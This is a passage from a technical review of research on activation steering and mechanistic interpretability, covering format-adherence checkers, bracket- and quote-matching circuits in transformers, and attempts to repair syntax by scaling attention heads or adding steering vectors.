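The filter makes the figure less misleading, but it also drops broken answers from the total, so they do not count as failures. This appears to matter. Six of the eight cases exceeded 65%, and four of those were at 97%, 95%, 85% and 67%. If each case had kept the same number of answers, the overall figure would be at least 59%. It is 53%, so the cases where steering worked must have lost more answers to the filter than the ones where it failed.

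A checker can also misclassify fluent answers. In one prompt, the system message demanded the present tense, while the user message demanded the past tense and asked for ways to save money. The unsteered model gave sensible advice in the past tense. The steered model replied, "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money", and went on to list other things the user would be unable to do. This reply is in the future tense and does not answer the question. The checker passed it as present tense because it mainly counts past-tense verbs and treats their absence as a sign of the present. The reply came from a steering strength of 5. The best result used a strength of 7, at which the same conflict scored 95%, one of the highest figures in the study. Some of the answers counted in that 95% may be similar misclassifications.

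A JSON checker can have the same weakness. The one in this study tests whether the entire response parses as a JSON object. If everything else counts as plain English, JSON with a missing bracket counts as obeying a system message that forbids JSON. The 85% could include such answers, while success in the other direction requires a complete, valid object.

In another example, steering strengthened the model's choice of JSON but made its answer invalid. The user asked for JSON, contrary to the system instructions, and the unsteered model returned a valid object with one field. Balp-Straffon and colleagues then subtracted the vector to push the model further towards following the user. The steered model wrote a nested object, but put the sentence "Here is the response in JSON format:" in front of it, so a strict parser would reject the answer. A later section describes a failed attempt to improve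 validity with steering.

This matters especially for steering because researchers use the same checkers to choose the layer and strength. IFEval's check for an answer divided into sections looks for the headings but not for any text beneath them. Stolfo and colleagues say that gaps like this sometimes led their procedure to select settings that steered too hard, since repetitive text with the right headings scores well. Balp-Straffon and colleagues revised 19 of their 41 checkers after reading through the answers.

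### Does a written instruction do as well?

The best evidence for usable directions is letter case, where two studies agree. Xie compared steering with a full written instruction on Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Lowercase | Uppercase |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 80.0% | 70.1% |
| Difference in means, no instruction | 95.6% | 65.5% |
| Best SAE feature reported, no instruction | 92.2% | 81.6% |

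Without an instruction or steering, the model never produced either. Together with the results on Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, this is fairly strong evidence that small models of that generation had directions for letter case, and that adding one could work better than giving an instruction. It also fits how steering works, since a constant push towards lowercase is appropriate at every token.

Adding a direction can probably move a model towards JSON, but none of these experiments showed that a program could read the output. The main positive finding, Xie's, comes from a single run on one model, and the answers began with a stray word. Two findings count against it. Stolfo and colleagues found no usable layer without an instruction in three models, including the one Xie used, and the Llama model did not write JSON when the system required it.

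A written instruction works better than steering in most of the cases tested. On IFEval, instructions alone gave 60% to 90% adherence and steering alone about 30%, although the steering figure includes formats for which no steering took place. Steering has even less room to improve on instructions in the newer study by Balp-Straffon and colleagues. All eight models followed a single instruction, with nothing contradicting it, at least 94% of the time on average, including Llama 3.1 8B, which often ignored the system message in a conflict. Some models also handle conflicts without steering, and in the Gemma 4 family, larger models favoured the system message more.

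Steering is therefore most promising where a model understands a format instruction but does not reliably follow it, as with letter case on the Gemma 2 models. It is still unclear whether this applies to JSON. Xie compared the JSON vector with one word added to the prompt, and that word alone produced JSON two times out of three. A fairer test would compare the vector with a full sentence asking for only JSON, on the same requests, and check both sets of answers with a strict parser.

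## How do models keep track of open brackets and quotes?

The right closing bracket or quotation mark depends on what the text has opened and not yet closed, so adding the same steering vector every time cannot produce it. To change how a model makes this choice, a researcher first has to find the circuit, which consists of the components that carry information about what is still open and the connections between them.

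### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers usually start the search with two inputs that differ in one detail and require different next tokens. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 tasks of this kind in Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In one, a string opens with either a double or a single quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same mark. The rest of the text is identical, so any difference between the model's two predictions must come from the opening mark. A convenient measure of this difference is the logit of the closing double mark minus that of the closing single mark.

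Activation patching shows where in the model the information travels. Suppose the logit difference is +4 after a double opening mark and −4 after a single one. The researcher runs the model on the single-mark input but replaces one component's output with its value from the double-mark run. If the logit difference rises from −4 to +2, the replacement alone accounts for 6 of the 8 points separating the two inputs, and the component probably carries much of the information about the opening mark. If it stays at −4, replacing that component alone has no effect.

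Patching cannot detect a component that does the same thing on both inputs, even if the task depends on it. In another of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string. The model needs the variable's name to look up its type, but both inputs in a pair use the same name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies it.

Ablation can find such components by removing each component's contribution, but the result depends on what the researcher puts in its place. Setting the output to zero may give the later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so the model may fail even if the component had little to do with the task. Gao and colleagues instead fix the output at its average over the training text.

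Testing every component separately takes many runs, so researchers often rank them first, for instance by direct logit attribution. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also estimate the influence of one part of the model on another. For an earlier part $c'$ and a later part $c$, they calculate

$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'} ,$$

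where $a$ is the activation of each part on the current input and $g$ measures how much the earlier part matters there. The derivative is the rate at which $a_c$ changes when $a_{c'}$ changes slightly. The star means that the calculation blocks every route through other parts, which leaves only the direct effect. The formula can go wrong because it extrapolates from small changes. If an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change hardly affects it, and the formula may give a low score to a part whose removal would matter a great deal.

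Gao and colleagues use pruning to search for the whole circuit at once. They attach a switch to every neuron, to every number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and to the numbers inside each attention head. They then train the switches so that the model does the task well with as few parts as possible. Any part that is switched off stays at its average value for every input and token. They keep the smallest circuit they can find with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

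Researchers then test the circuit in two ways. To test sufficiency, they ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the model can still do the task. To test necessity, they ablate only the circuit and see whether the model fails. A circuit can pass one test and not the other. For example, if a model has two separate mechanisms for closing quotes, each may be sufficient, but removing only one will do little harm.

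### Counting brackets by averaging

Theoretical work on Dyck languages offers one possible answer to what a bracket circuit might compute. A Dyck language consists of all the correctly nested strings that can be made from a given set of brackets. With round and square brackets, `([])` is in the language and `([)]` is not. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that a two-layer transformer can generate any Dyck language as long as the depth never exceeds some limit $D$.

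An ordinary program would keep a counter, adding 1 at each opening bracket and subtracting 1 at each closing one. An attention head can get a similar result by averaging. For each token, a head computes three things: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, gives more weight to the tokens that match better, and takes the weighted average of their values. In Yao and colleagues' first layer, one head has the same query and key everywhere, so all tokens get equal weight. Its value is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing bracket. After $i$ tokens, with depth $d_i$, the head's output is

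$$\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j\le i} v_j = \frac{d_i}{i}.$$

Dyck strings contain only brackets. To apply the idea to a list of numbers, let all other tokens have the value 0. Here is the start of a nested list:

| Position | Token | Value | Depth | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[` | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | `[` | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | `1` | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | `,` | 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | `2` | 0 | 2 | 2/5 |
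| 6 | `]` | −1 | 1 | 1/6 |

After six tokens one bracket is still open, so the signal is 1/6. But the signal shrinks as the text grows, so a depth of 2 after 20 tokens gives the same signal, 0.1, as a depth of 1 after 10 tokens.

Yao and colleagues use normalisation to solve this problem. The first layer turns the average into a pair of numbers in the proportion $D+2-d$ to $d$, and normalisation rescales the pair to length 1, which cancels the factor $1/i$. The result is

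$$\mathbf{d} = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta), \qquad \theta = \arctan\frac{d}{D+2-d}.$$

With a limit of $D=3$, a depth of 1 gives the proportion 4 to 1, which rescales to about (0.97, 0.24). In theory, this pair does not depend on how many tokens came before.

Depth alone does not determine which closing bracket is right. After `{ [ 1 , 2 ]` the depth is again 1, but the bracket still open is a curly one. The second layer therefore has to find the opening bracket that needs a match. From position $i$, one of its heads gives each position $j$ so far the score

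$$20D^2\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j + 2o_j + \frac{j}{n},$$

where $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the length of the text. The first term is largest when the two depths are equal, and the factor $20D^2$ is big enough to rule out opening brackets at other depths. The second term favours opening brackets over other tokens, and the third favours the most recent of them. In the example, the only opening bracket at depth 1 is `{`, so the head attends to it and copies its type. The feed-forward network can then raise the logit for `}`.

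Yao and colleagues tested whether transformers can learn a solution through training. They trained small models on strings of up to 700 tokens, with eight kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep, and tested them on strings of up to 1,400 tokens. Models with at least two layers closed brackets almost perfectly on the longer strings, but only if they received each token's position as a single number that rises steadily through the text. Models that used either of the two standard ways of encoding position did well at the training lengths but failed to generalise to longer strings. The experiment shows that transformers can learn the task, but not that they learn to do it using the two steps in the proof.

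### Different networks can match brackets equally well

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) looked for the second of these steps in trained networks. If a two-layer transformer worked as in the proof, its second layer would attend, at each token, to the most recent unclosed bracket. In models with at least 97% accuracy, the second layer usually did not do this. Attention patterns also varied widely between models, even when the researchers severely restricted the architecture.

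Wen and colleagues then worked out what the second layer has to do, on the assumption that the first layer has labelled each bracket with its kind and depth. A pair of brackets that has opened and closed should not affect later predictions, so the contributions of its two brackets must cancel. Write $s(q,b)$ for the second layer's attention score for bracket $b$ when the current token is the closing bracket $q$. For any matching pair, the difference

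$$s(q,\text{open}) - s(q,\text{close})$$

has to be the same for every $q$. The two attention weights are then always in the same ratio, and values of the right size can cancel. The proof inserts more and more matching pairs into a string. Since these should never change the prediction, their contributions must cancel.

A head that attends equally to every token meets this condition, because all its scores are the same. Once the closed pairs have cancelled, its average contains one term for each bracket still open, and a feed-forward network can pick out the deepest. A plot of this head's attention would be uniform and show no sign of brackets, even though the network closes them correctly.

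Individual weight matrices can be just as uninformative. Wen and colleagues prove that removing some weights from a large enough random transformer can leave a close approximation of any smaller transformer. A matrix that looks random may therefore belong to a network that does the task well.

This is an objection to interpreting a single head or matrix by inspecting it. Wen and colleagues say their results do not contradict work that traces a circuit through a particular model. The results also do not rule out learning something by removing a single component and measuring what changes, although that method has its own problems.

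### Removing one head from a model of molecules

Jindal and Ju (2026), in *SMolLM*, disabled single attention heads in very small models that write molecules as text. The notation, SMILES, marks branches with parentheses, as in `CC(=O)O` for acetic acid. Each model has one transformer layer with four heads and runs it eight times for every token. For each of the 32 combinations of head and pass, the researchers set that head's output to zero during that pass and generated 2,000 molecules. They tested three separately trained models of each size, 53,000 and 206,000 parameters.

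In each training run, they identified the head that mattered most for brackets. The table gives the average rise in bracket errors, in percentage points, when they removed this head:

| Pass in which they removed the head | 206,000 parameters | 53,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +23 | +10 |
| 2 | +17 | +5 |
| 3 | +5 | +2 |
| 4 or later | under 2 | under 2 |

Removing one head for one pass broke the brackets in nearly a quarter of the larger model's molecules, whereas the intact model makes almost no bracket errors. The removal did not increase the other two main kinds of error, unpaired ring markers and atoms with an impossible number of bonds. Removing any other head did not raise bracket errors by as much as 2 percentage points.

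Jindal and Ju conclude that the larger model matches brackets with one head and the smaller model uses several. The evidence that the smaller model uses several is weak. In one of its training runs, removing any single head in the first pass raised bracket errors by at most 3 points. But the largest increase from removing one head averages 10 points over three runs, so it must average about 13 in the other two. The most important head also differs between runs of the smaller model, but this is true of the larger model too.

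In a control experiment, Jindal and Ju removed the entire first pass from the larger model. Bracket errors did not rise, and the share of valid molecules fell by only 0.5 points. They take this as evidence that the damage is specific to one head, but the result is puzzling because it also means that the model can match brackets without anything this head does in the first pass. One possible explanation is that the second pass, which uses the same weights, can do the work of the first if it receives the original input, but not if it receives the output of a first pass with one head missing.

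The study avoids Wen and colleagues' objection insofar as it measures the effect of removing the head instead of relying on attention patterns. Removing the head impairs the model's handling of brackets and little else, but this does not show that the head matches brackets, let alone how.

### Which kind of bracket is open?

Bushnaq and colleagues studied a more ordinary language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on a large public collection of text. After the input `< u , v`, the model gives the correct closing bracket, `>`, a probability of 0.547. Only one bracket is open, so the model mainly has to identify its kind.

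The researchers do not use heads and neurons as their units, because one computation can be spread over several heads. They split each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of simple parts,

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top},$$

where each part responds to one direction in its input, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and adds to one direction in its output, $\mathbf{u}_c$. They fit the parts so that only a few matter on any one input and the rest can be removed, in any combination, with little effect. About 10,000 parts are in use in the whole model.

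To see which parts matter for the closing bracket, they removed some of them from the full model:

| Parts removed | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| One feed-forward part in layer 3 | 0.158 |
| One feed-forward part in layer 2 | 0.243 |
| Both of these feed-forward parts | 0.046 |
| The circuit's attention outputs in layer 1 | 0.015 |
| The circuit's attention outputs in layer 2 | 0.02 |
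| All but one of the circuit's attention outputs in layer 3 | 0.498 |

When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the two feed-forward parts, much of the lost probability went to other delimiters such as `)`. The model therefore still had some information that a bracket was open, but not that it was an angle bracket. Removing the attention outputs in layer 2 had a similar effect, raising the probability of `)` from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of `]` from 0.015 to 0.075. Removing the attention outputs in layer 1 erased more of the information about the bracket, and the most likely next token was the end-of-document marker.

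The two attention layers work partly in sequence. Layer 1 brings in information about the opening bracket, which helps form a query in layer 2 that matches the keys of opening brackets. Yao and colleagues' construction also uses one attention layer to prepare the search in the next, but its first layer passes on a depth, while layer 1 here seems to pass on information about the bracket itself.

Bushnaq and colleagues also show how a simplified version of a model can mislead. They pruned the model for this prediction in two ways. First, they removed everything outside the circuit at once, much as in the usual sufficiency test. This left only 14 parts, which still predicted `>`. Second, they added an adversary, which searches for the combination of outside parts whose removal does the most damage. A circuit that contains everything that matters should still make the prediction whichever outside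 parts are removed. Under this stricter test, the circuit needed 158 parts, and the 14-part version failed completely.

The small circuit does well partly because removing the rest of the model also removes whatever favours other tokens. In a similar test on a sentence about a princess, a circuit of six parts gave the right word a higher probability than the full model did. Simplifying the model can also reverse the conclusion about which parts are necessary. With everything outside the 158-part circuit removed, also removing the layer-1 attention outputs left the probability of `>` at almost 1. In the full model, the same removal cut it to 0.015.

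This objection does not apply to the fall from 0.547 to 0.046, because Bushnaq and colleagues measured it in the full model. The fall is convincing evidence that those two parts matter on this prompt. But the result comes from one prompt, and the researchers have traced only some of the paths through the 158 parts, so it does not explain how the model closes brackets in general.

### A circuit that predicts its own failures

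Gao and colleagues made the problem easier by training models with simpler circuits. In their weight-sparse transformers, nearly all weights are zero, so each neuron connects to very few others. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For the same tasks, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to reach a given level of ability, so they are suited to research rather than practical use.

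The circuit for closing quotation marks has only 12 nodes, the small units that the pruning switches control, and nine connections. It works in two steps:

1. The first feed-forward layer produces two numbers from the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the string is due to close, an attention head uses the first number as a key, which directs its attention to the opening mark. It copies the second number from there, and the sign of that number determines which closing mark the model favours.

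The same head thus favours a double quotation mark in one text and a single one in another. It might make sense to scale the output of this kind of component.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or a nested list with `]]`. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to all tokens and averages a number that marks opening brackets, so its output is larger in nested lists. A head in layer 4 turns this difference into a yes-or-no signal using an attention sink, a fixed alternative that absorbs the head's attention when no token scores highly enough. In a flat list, the scores stay far below the sink's, so the head contributes almost nothing. In a nested list, they rise well above it, and the head makes `]]` more likely.

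The averaging is the same as in Yao and colleagues' first layer. But as Gao and colleagues describe the circuit, it adds up opening brackets without subtracting closing ones, and it has no step that corrects for the length of the text. They used this understanding to predict two failures:

- Unmatched opening brackets in a code comment should raise the average and make a flat list look nested. With such a comment, the model did close a flat list with `]]`.
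- A very long nested list should dilute the average until the list looks flat. The model did start to close long nested lists with a single `]`, and it failed just when the depth signal became too weak.

Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, so this weakness is not unique to sparse models. An easy further test would be to give the model text containing a list that has already ended. This should also mislead the model if the circuit does not subtract closing brackets.

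The pruning that produced these circuits was not adversarial, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the resulting problem affects much of the work on circuits. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the supposedly irrelevant parts take values from other inputs instead of being fixed at their average. They also simplified the bracket circuit by hand, removing some redundant parts and enlarging the output of others to compensate. However, ablating the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, which is evidence that the circuits are necessary.

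The predicted failures are even stronger evidence. The long-list failure occurred in the full, unpruned model, on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. If the circuit existed only in the simplified version, the full model would be unlikely to fail in the same unusual way. Of the circuits in the three studies, the bracket counter therefore has the evidence that best addresses both Wen and colleagues' objection and the problem with simplified models. The quote circuit also covers the complete path from the opening mark to the prediction, which addresses Wen and colleagues' objection, but it has no comparable test on new kinds of input.

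Other evidence suggests that the quote circuit applies beyond sparse models. Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model to match the computations of an existing four-layer dense model, along with maps that translate activations between the two. The sparse model had a similar quote circuit. On a string that opened with a double quote, they changed the sparse model's activation for quote type to its value for a single quote, then translated this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

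This is activation steering with a direction taken from a circuit and a strength that varies from token to token. In a second test, the researchers tried to make the dense model write a colon after `return True`, as if the line had been `while True`. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than in the first test. Both interventions made the wrong token more likely, so they show that these activations influence punctuation, but not that changing them can correct a model's own errors. Rai and colleagues attempted that kind of correction for parentheses.

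## Can intervening on the model repair invalid syntax?

Two experiments had opposite results. Rai and colleagues strengthened a few attention heads, and several models that had never closed four parentheses correctly then did so almost every time. Panahi (2026), in *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON*, added a steering vector meant to make a model's JSON more valid, and the share of valid outputs fell from 86.8% to 24.4%. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether scaling components repairs syntax while adding vectors damages it, though there is a theoretical reason to expect something like this.

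### One line of Python

Rai and colleagues tested seven models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on a line of code that needs closing. A comment describes what to print, and the code below it breaks off after a number:

```
#print the string 819
print(str(str(819
```

The correct next token here is `)))`. The other three sub-tasks use zero, one or three `str(` calls, so they need one, two or four closing parentheses. For each sub-task, Rai and colleagues made 350 prompts to study the components, 150 to choose settings and 150 for the final test. Within a sub-task, the prompts differ only in the three-digit number.

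All seven models closed one or two parentheses almost perfectly. Some had trouble closing three, and all had trouble closing four. Model size explains little of this pattern, since GPT-2 XL never closed three parentheses correctly, while the much smaller GPT-2 Medium did so 93% of the time.

### Which components favour the right token?

To find out what goes wrong, Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last token and checked which of the four closing tokens scored highest. A head passes a sub-task if the correct token scores highest on at least 70% of the prompts. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, 27 pass exactly one sub-task, six pass two, and one, head 0 in layer 30 (L30H0), passes all four.

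Passing one sub-task is weak evidence that a head tracks the number of open parentheses, because a head that favours `)` after any text scores 100% on the prompts that need one parenthesis and 0% on the others. A head that passes several sub-tasks must respond to that number or to something that varies with it.

L30H0 is right almost 100% of the time on every sub-task, compared with an average of 96% for the whole model. But the head has an easier task, because it only has to rank four tokens correctly, while the model's choice has to beat the entire vocabulary. In a related task with four kinds of bracket, from *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), the right closing bracket ranked first among all tokens 59.5% of the time, but first among the four closing brackets 86.0% of the time. Most of the errors in that task were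 opening brackets, which the grammar usually allowed, so the gap is probably smaller for Rai and colleagues' prompts.

The head attends mainly to `print`, the first function name, whose parenthesis is still open. Attending there makes sense, but it doesn't explain how the head gets the count. Rai and colleagues also don't report removing L30H0 by itself, whereas Jindal and Ju did this with the bracket head in their molecule models.

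Feed-forward neurons are more limited. Each neuron has a fixed vector, so it ranks tokens in a fixed order, which reverses when its multiplier is negative. In CodeLlama, neuron 11 of layer 19 has `)` among its ten lowest tokens and both `)))` and `))))` among its top 50. Its multiplier averages −1.04 when one closing parenthesis is needed, which reverses the ranking and promotes `)`, and 1.29 when four are needed, which promotes `))))`.

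The neuron also promotes `)))`, because both tokens are near the top of its ranking. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion. They argue that a neuron can handle at most two of the four sub-tasks, one for each end of its ranking. Among the CodeLlama neurons with a closing token near at least one end, they found six that pass two sub-tasks and none that pass more.

### Too many unreliable components

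A component can rank the right token first when it is needed but also promote it when it is wrong, so Rai and colleagues also measure recall and precision. They count a token as promoted if its logit is at least half of the component's highest logit. Recall is how often the component promotes the token when the prompt needs it, and precision is how often the token is right when the component promotes it. They balanced the prompts so that half needed the token, which means a head that promotes `)` every time would have perfect recall but only 50% precision.

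Some components had high recall, but none had high precision. The model picks a closing token by adding up the contributions of many components, most of which raise the scores of several closing tokens at once or of the wrong one. Rai and colleagues conclude that models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones, not because reliable ones are missing.

Part of this is true by arithmetic. Logits are sums, so whenever the wrong token has the highest logit, the components favouring it must have contributed more than those favouring the right one. The claim that failing models contain reliable components is empirical. L30H0 is good evidence for it in CodeLlama, but CodeLlama rarely fails. Llama2-7b closes four parentheses correctly only 1% of the time. Only two of its heads pass more than one sub-task, and neither passes the one with four parentheses. Four other heads pass only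 that sub-task, so this test can't rule out that they favour `))))` after any text.

### Strengthening the best heads

RASteer, the repair method that Rai and colleagues built on this diagnosis, has three steps:

1. Rank the components by how many sub-tasks they pass.
2. Order those with equal numbers by their F1 score, a single figure that is high only if recall and precision are both high.
3. Multiply the output of the top few by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0.

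They chose the scaling factor separately for each model, using the prompts reserved for choosing settings. They scaled up the same heads for all four sub-tasks and at every token, because in practice nobody would know in advance how many parentheses a line will need.

Scaling heads brought all seven models to about 100% on three parentheses. The results for four were nearly as good:

| Model | Three, before | Four, before | Four, after | Heads scaled |
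|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | Not repaired | 60 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | About 100% | 10 or more |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | About 100% | 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | About 100% | 5 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | About 100% | 10 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | About 100% | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | About 100% | 5 |

The paper reports ten heads for GPT-2 Medium in one place and more than ten in another. Rai and colleagues could not explain the failure on GPT-2 Small, whose heads have F1 scores similar to those in GPT-2 Medium.

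Scaling neurons alone had little effect, especially in the smaller models. In GPT-2 XL, scaling sixty neurons did not change accuracy on the three-parenthesis case, while scaling five attention heads raised it from 0% to 100%. This fits the finding that single neurons cannot separate the four cases.

Heads that matter for a task are not always good ones to scale. For comparison, Rai and colleagues used activation patching to find a circuit for each sub-task, then scaled the heads with the largest effects. This worked about as well as RASteer in the models above a billion parameters, but it did not help the three smaller ones on the four-parenthesis sub-task. The comparison is a little unfair, because patching needs prompts that the model gets right. The smaller models never got four parentheses right, so their circuits came from the easier sub-tasks.

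Heads that write directly to the logits are safer targets than heads that act at earlier tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, scaling ten RASteer heads gave about 100% accuracy. When Rai and colleagues also scaled five circuit heads that act at earlier tokens, accuracy fell to 4%, and with ten such heads it fell almost to zero. Those heads affect the answer only by passing information to later components, which may respond badly to a signal much stronger than usual.

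Models can also contain redundant mechanisms. In Pythia, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each brought accuracy to about 100%. Finding a set that works therefore doesn't show that the model normally depends on it.

### How large is the gain?

An increase from 0% to 100% may take only a small change in the logits, so it does not necessarily mean that the model has gained a new ability. The prompts in a sub-task are so alike that a model which gives the wrong token a slightly higher logit than the right one on one prompt will probably do so on nearly all of them. A small shift in favour of the right token would then correct them all. Because the prompts are so similar, the test prompts barely test generalisation, even though they contain numbers that the ranking prompts did not.

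The template also makes the problem easier than real bracket matching. None of its parentheses close before the end, so counting the opening ones gives the right answer. In `print(str(len("819")`, three parentheses have opened and one has closed, so the next token should be `))`. A head that counts only opening parentheses would get this wrong, and the bracket-counting circuit in Gao and colleagues' sparse models might too. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may exaggerate how well their method works.

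They did check ordinary programming for damage, using HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. Scaling the top 20 heads had these effects:

| Model | Before | After | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 30.48% | 29.87% | −1 |
| Llama2-7b | 11.58% | 17.07% | +9 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 10.36% | 10.97% | +1 |

With up to 60 heads scaled, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 percentage points. The results are reassuring about side effects but provide little evidence about repair. A HumanEval problem counts as solved if the program passes its tests, and Rai and colleagues do not report how many failures came from unbalanced parentheses, before or after scaling. Llama2's nine extra solved problems could therefore have a cause other than repaired parentheses.

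The method has some use beyond syntax. Scaling 30 heads raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14.4% to 34.7%. GPT-2 XL could not add or subtract at all, and scaling did not change this, as one would expect if scaling only strengthens what a model already does.

### A vector that broke JSON

Panahi's task was closer to everyday use. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B (494 million parameters), had to list the personal details in a text as JSON, with a `text` field and a `label` field for each item. Without training for the task, 86.8% of its outputs were valid JSON, but it found almost none of the right details, with a content F1 score of 7.7%.

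To build the steering vector, Panahi collected 100 pairs of examples. In each pair, one example was well-formed JSON with the right details, and the other was malformed or had the wrong details. He took the difference in means between the good and bad examples, multiplied it by a strength of 0.5, 1, 2 or 5, and added the result at layers 12 to 15 of the model's 24.

The steered model often put quotation marks in the wrong places, as in `{"text: john@example.com, label": email}`. The unsteered example Panahi shows is merely missing its last square bracket. Here are all the versions he reports, most of them tested on 500 texts:

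| Method | Valid JSON | Content F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.8% | 7.7% |
| Vector built into attention biases | About 70% (estimate) | About 20% (estimate) |
| Vector added to the residual stream | 24.4% | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 96.6% | 91.2% |
| Fine-tuning layers 12–15 | 67.4% | Not given |
| Fine-tuning layers 12–15, then vector | 42.2% | Not given |
| Fine-tuning all layers, then vector | 36.8% | Not given |
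| Fine-tuning all layers with vector present | 31.6% | Not given |
| Fine-tuning and constrained decoding | 100% | 85.8% |

For the second row, Panahi multiplied the vector by the weights that compute queries, keys and values, and stored the results as constants in the attention layers. This has the same effect as adding the vector only to the input of attention. Both figures in that row are estimates, so they are weak evidence.

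Panahi measures every loss in the combined versions from 67.4%, the result of fine-tuning four layers. This understates the damage to the fully fine-tuned model, which steering took from 96.6% to 36.8%, a fall of 59.8 points rather than the 30.6 in his table. Steering was not the only change to the four layers that made the JSON worse, since fine-tuning them without a vector lowered the result to 67.4% from 86.8% before fine-tuning.

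The perfect score in the last row includes the 13.8% of outputs that a separate program repaired after the model had finished, so 86.2% parsed unaided. Without the constraint, the fine-tuned model in this comparison reached 98.0%. Panahi attributes the repairs to outputs that hit the length limit. His published code also checks only the first character of each token, so it would accept a token of two curly brackets where only one was expected. The constraint nearly doubled the time per output, from 2.5 to 4.6 seconds, and content F1 fell from 90.0% to 85.8%.

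### A constant push and a changing state

Panahi's explanation is that steering can control meaning, such as tone, but not syntax, which requires tracking which delimiters are open. A numerical example helps assess the claim about syntax. Suppose a model must choose between `]` and `}`, and writes `]` if the margin, the logit of `]` minus the logit of `}`, is positive. One head tracks the open bracket and adds +2 to the margin inside a list and −2 outside it. The other components add amounts that vary with the text.

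| Bracket due | Tracking head | Other components | Margin | Margin with constant +2 | Margin with head doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `]` | +2 | −3 | −1, wrong | +1, right | +1, right |
| `}` | −2 | −1 | −3, right | −1, right | −5, right |
| `}` | −2 | +3 | +1, wrong | +3, wrong | −1, right |

The constant push is always toward `]`, so it corrects the first case, leaves the second correct and makes the third worse. No other constant would do better, because the first case needs a push above +1 and the third needs one below −1. Doubling the head's contribution corrects both errors, because that contribution changes sign with the state.

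However, if a model is always biased towards the same token, a constant push of the right size can correct the bias without breaking the other cases. In the first two rows, a push of +2 does this, while +4 would break the second case. The errors that Rai and colleagues repaired may have come from such a bias. Most of the models failed mainly on four parentheses, and a modest constant push towards `))))` might have been enough to fix them. Rai and colleagues did not try one, reasoning that the task offers no obvious vector to use.

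Scaling has a similar weakness, since it needs a component that tracks the state correctly. Doubling the contribution of the head in the table would have no effect if that contribution were zero, and would make the wrong bracket more likely if the head favoured it.

### Why this isn't an impossibility proof

The table includes only a vector's direct effect on the logits. Its indirect effects can vary with the text because the later layers are nonlinear. For example, a neuron might promote `]` only when its input is above zero. If its input is 0 inside a list and −2 outside, it is inactive in both places. Adding the same vector in both places might raise the input by 1, to 1 inside the list and −1 outside, so the neuron would then promote `]` only inside the list.

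In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) proved that a simple network with fixed random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if only its biases are adjusted, provided it has enough units. Biases are constants added to each unit's input, and here they turn off the units that the function does not need. The researchers tested this on seven image-recognition tasks, using the same random weights throughout and a different set of biases for each task. On most of the tasks, the network did about as well as one with all its weights trained.

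This doesn't mean that a steering vector can fix brackets. Williams and colleagues set the bias of every unit separately, whereas a vector in the residual stream affects thousands of neurons through fixed weights. Their proof also needs extremely wide layers, but it does rule out the general argument that a constant input can only have a constant effect.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained constant vectors to add to a model's layers and matched the maths performance of models fully fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Solving a maths problem requires different tokens at each step, so these vectors must do more than favour a few fixed words. But *Small Vectors, Big Effects* found that in Llama 3.1 8B, trained vectors added at almost any layer produce a similar average shift by the last layer. Part of their effect may therefore be the same at every token.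 The average doesn't show how much the shift varies between tokens, and neither study tested the vectors on brackets.

Another option is to replace the fixed vector with one computed from the model's current activations. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) does this for medical reports, using a small trained network. Such a network could in principle add one vector inside a list and another outside it, but it would have to be trained to distinguish the two cases.

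### Other explanations for the collapse

A fixed vector may well be poorly suited to placing quotation marks, but at least three other features of Panahi's experiment could have ruined the output.

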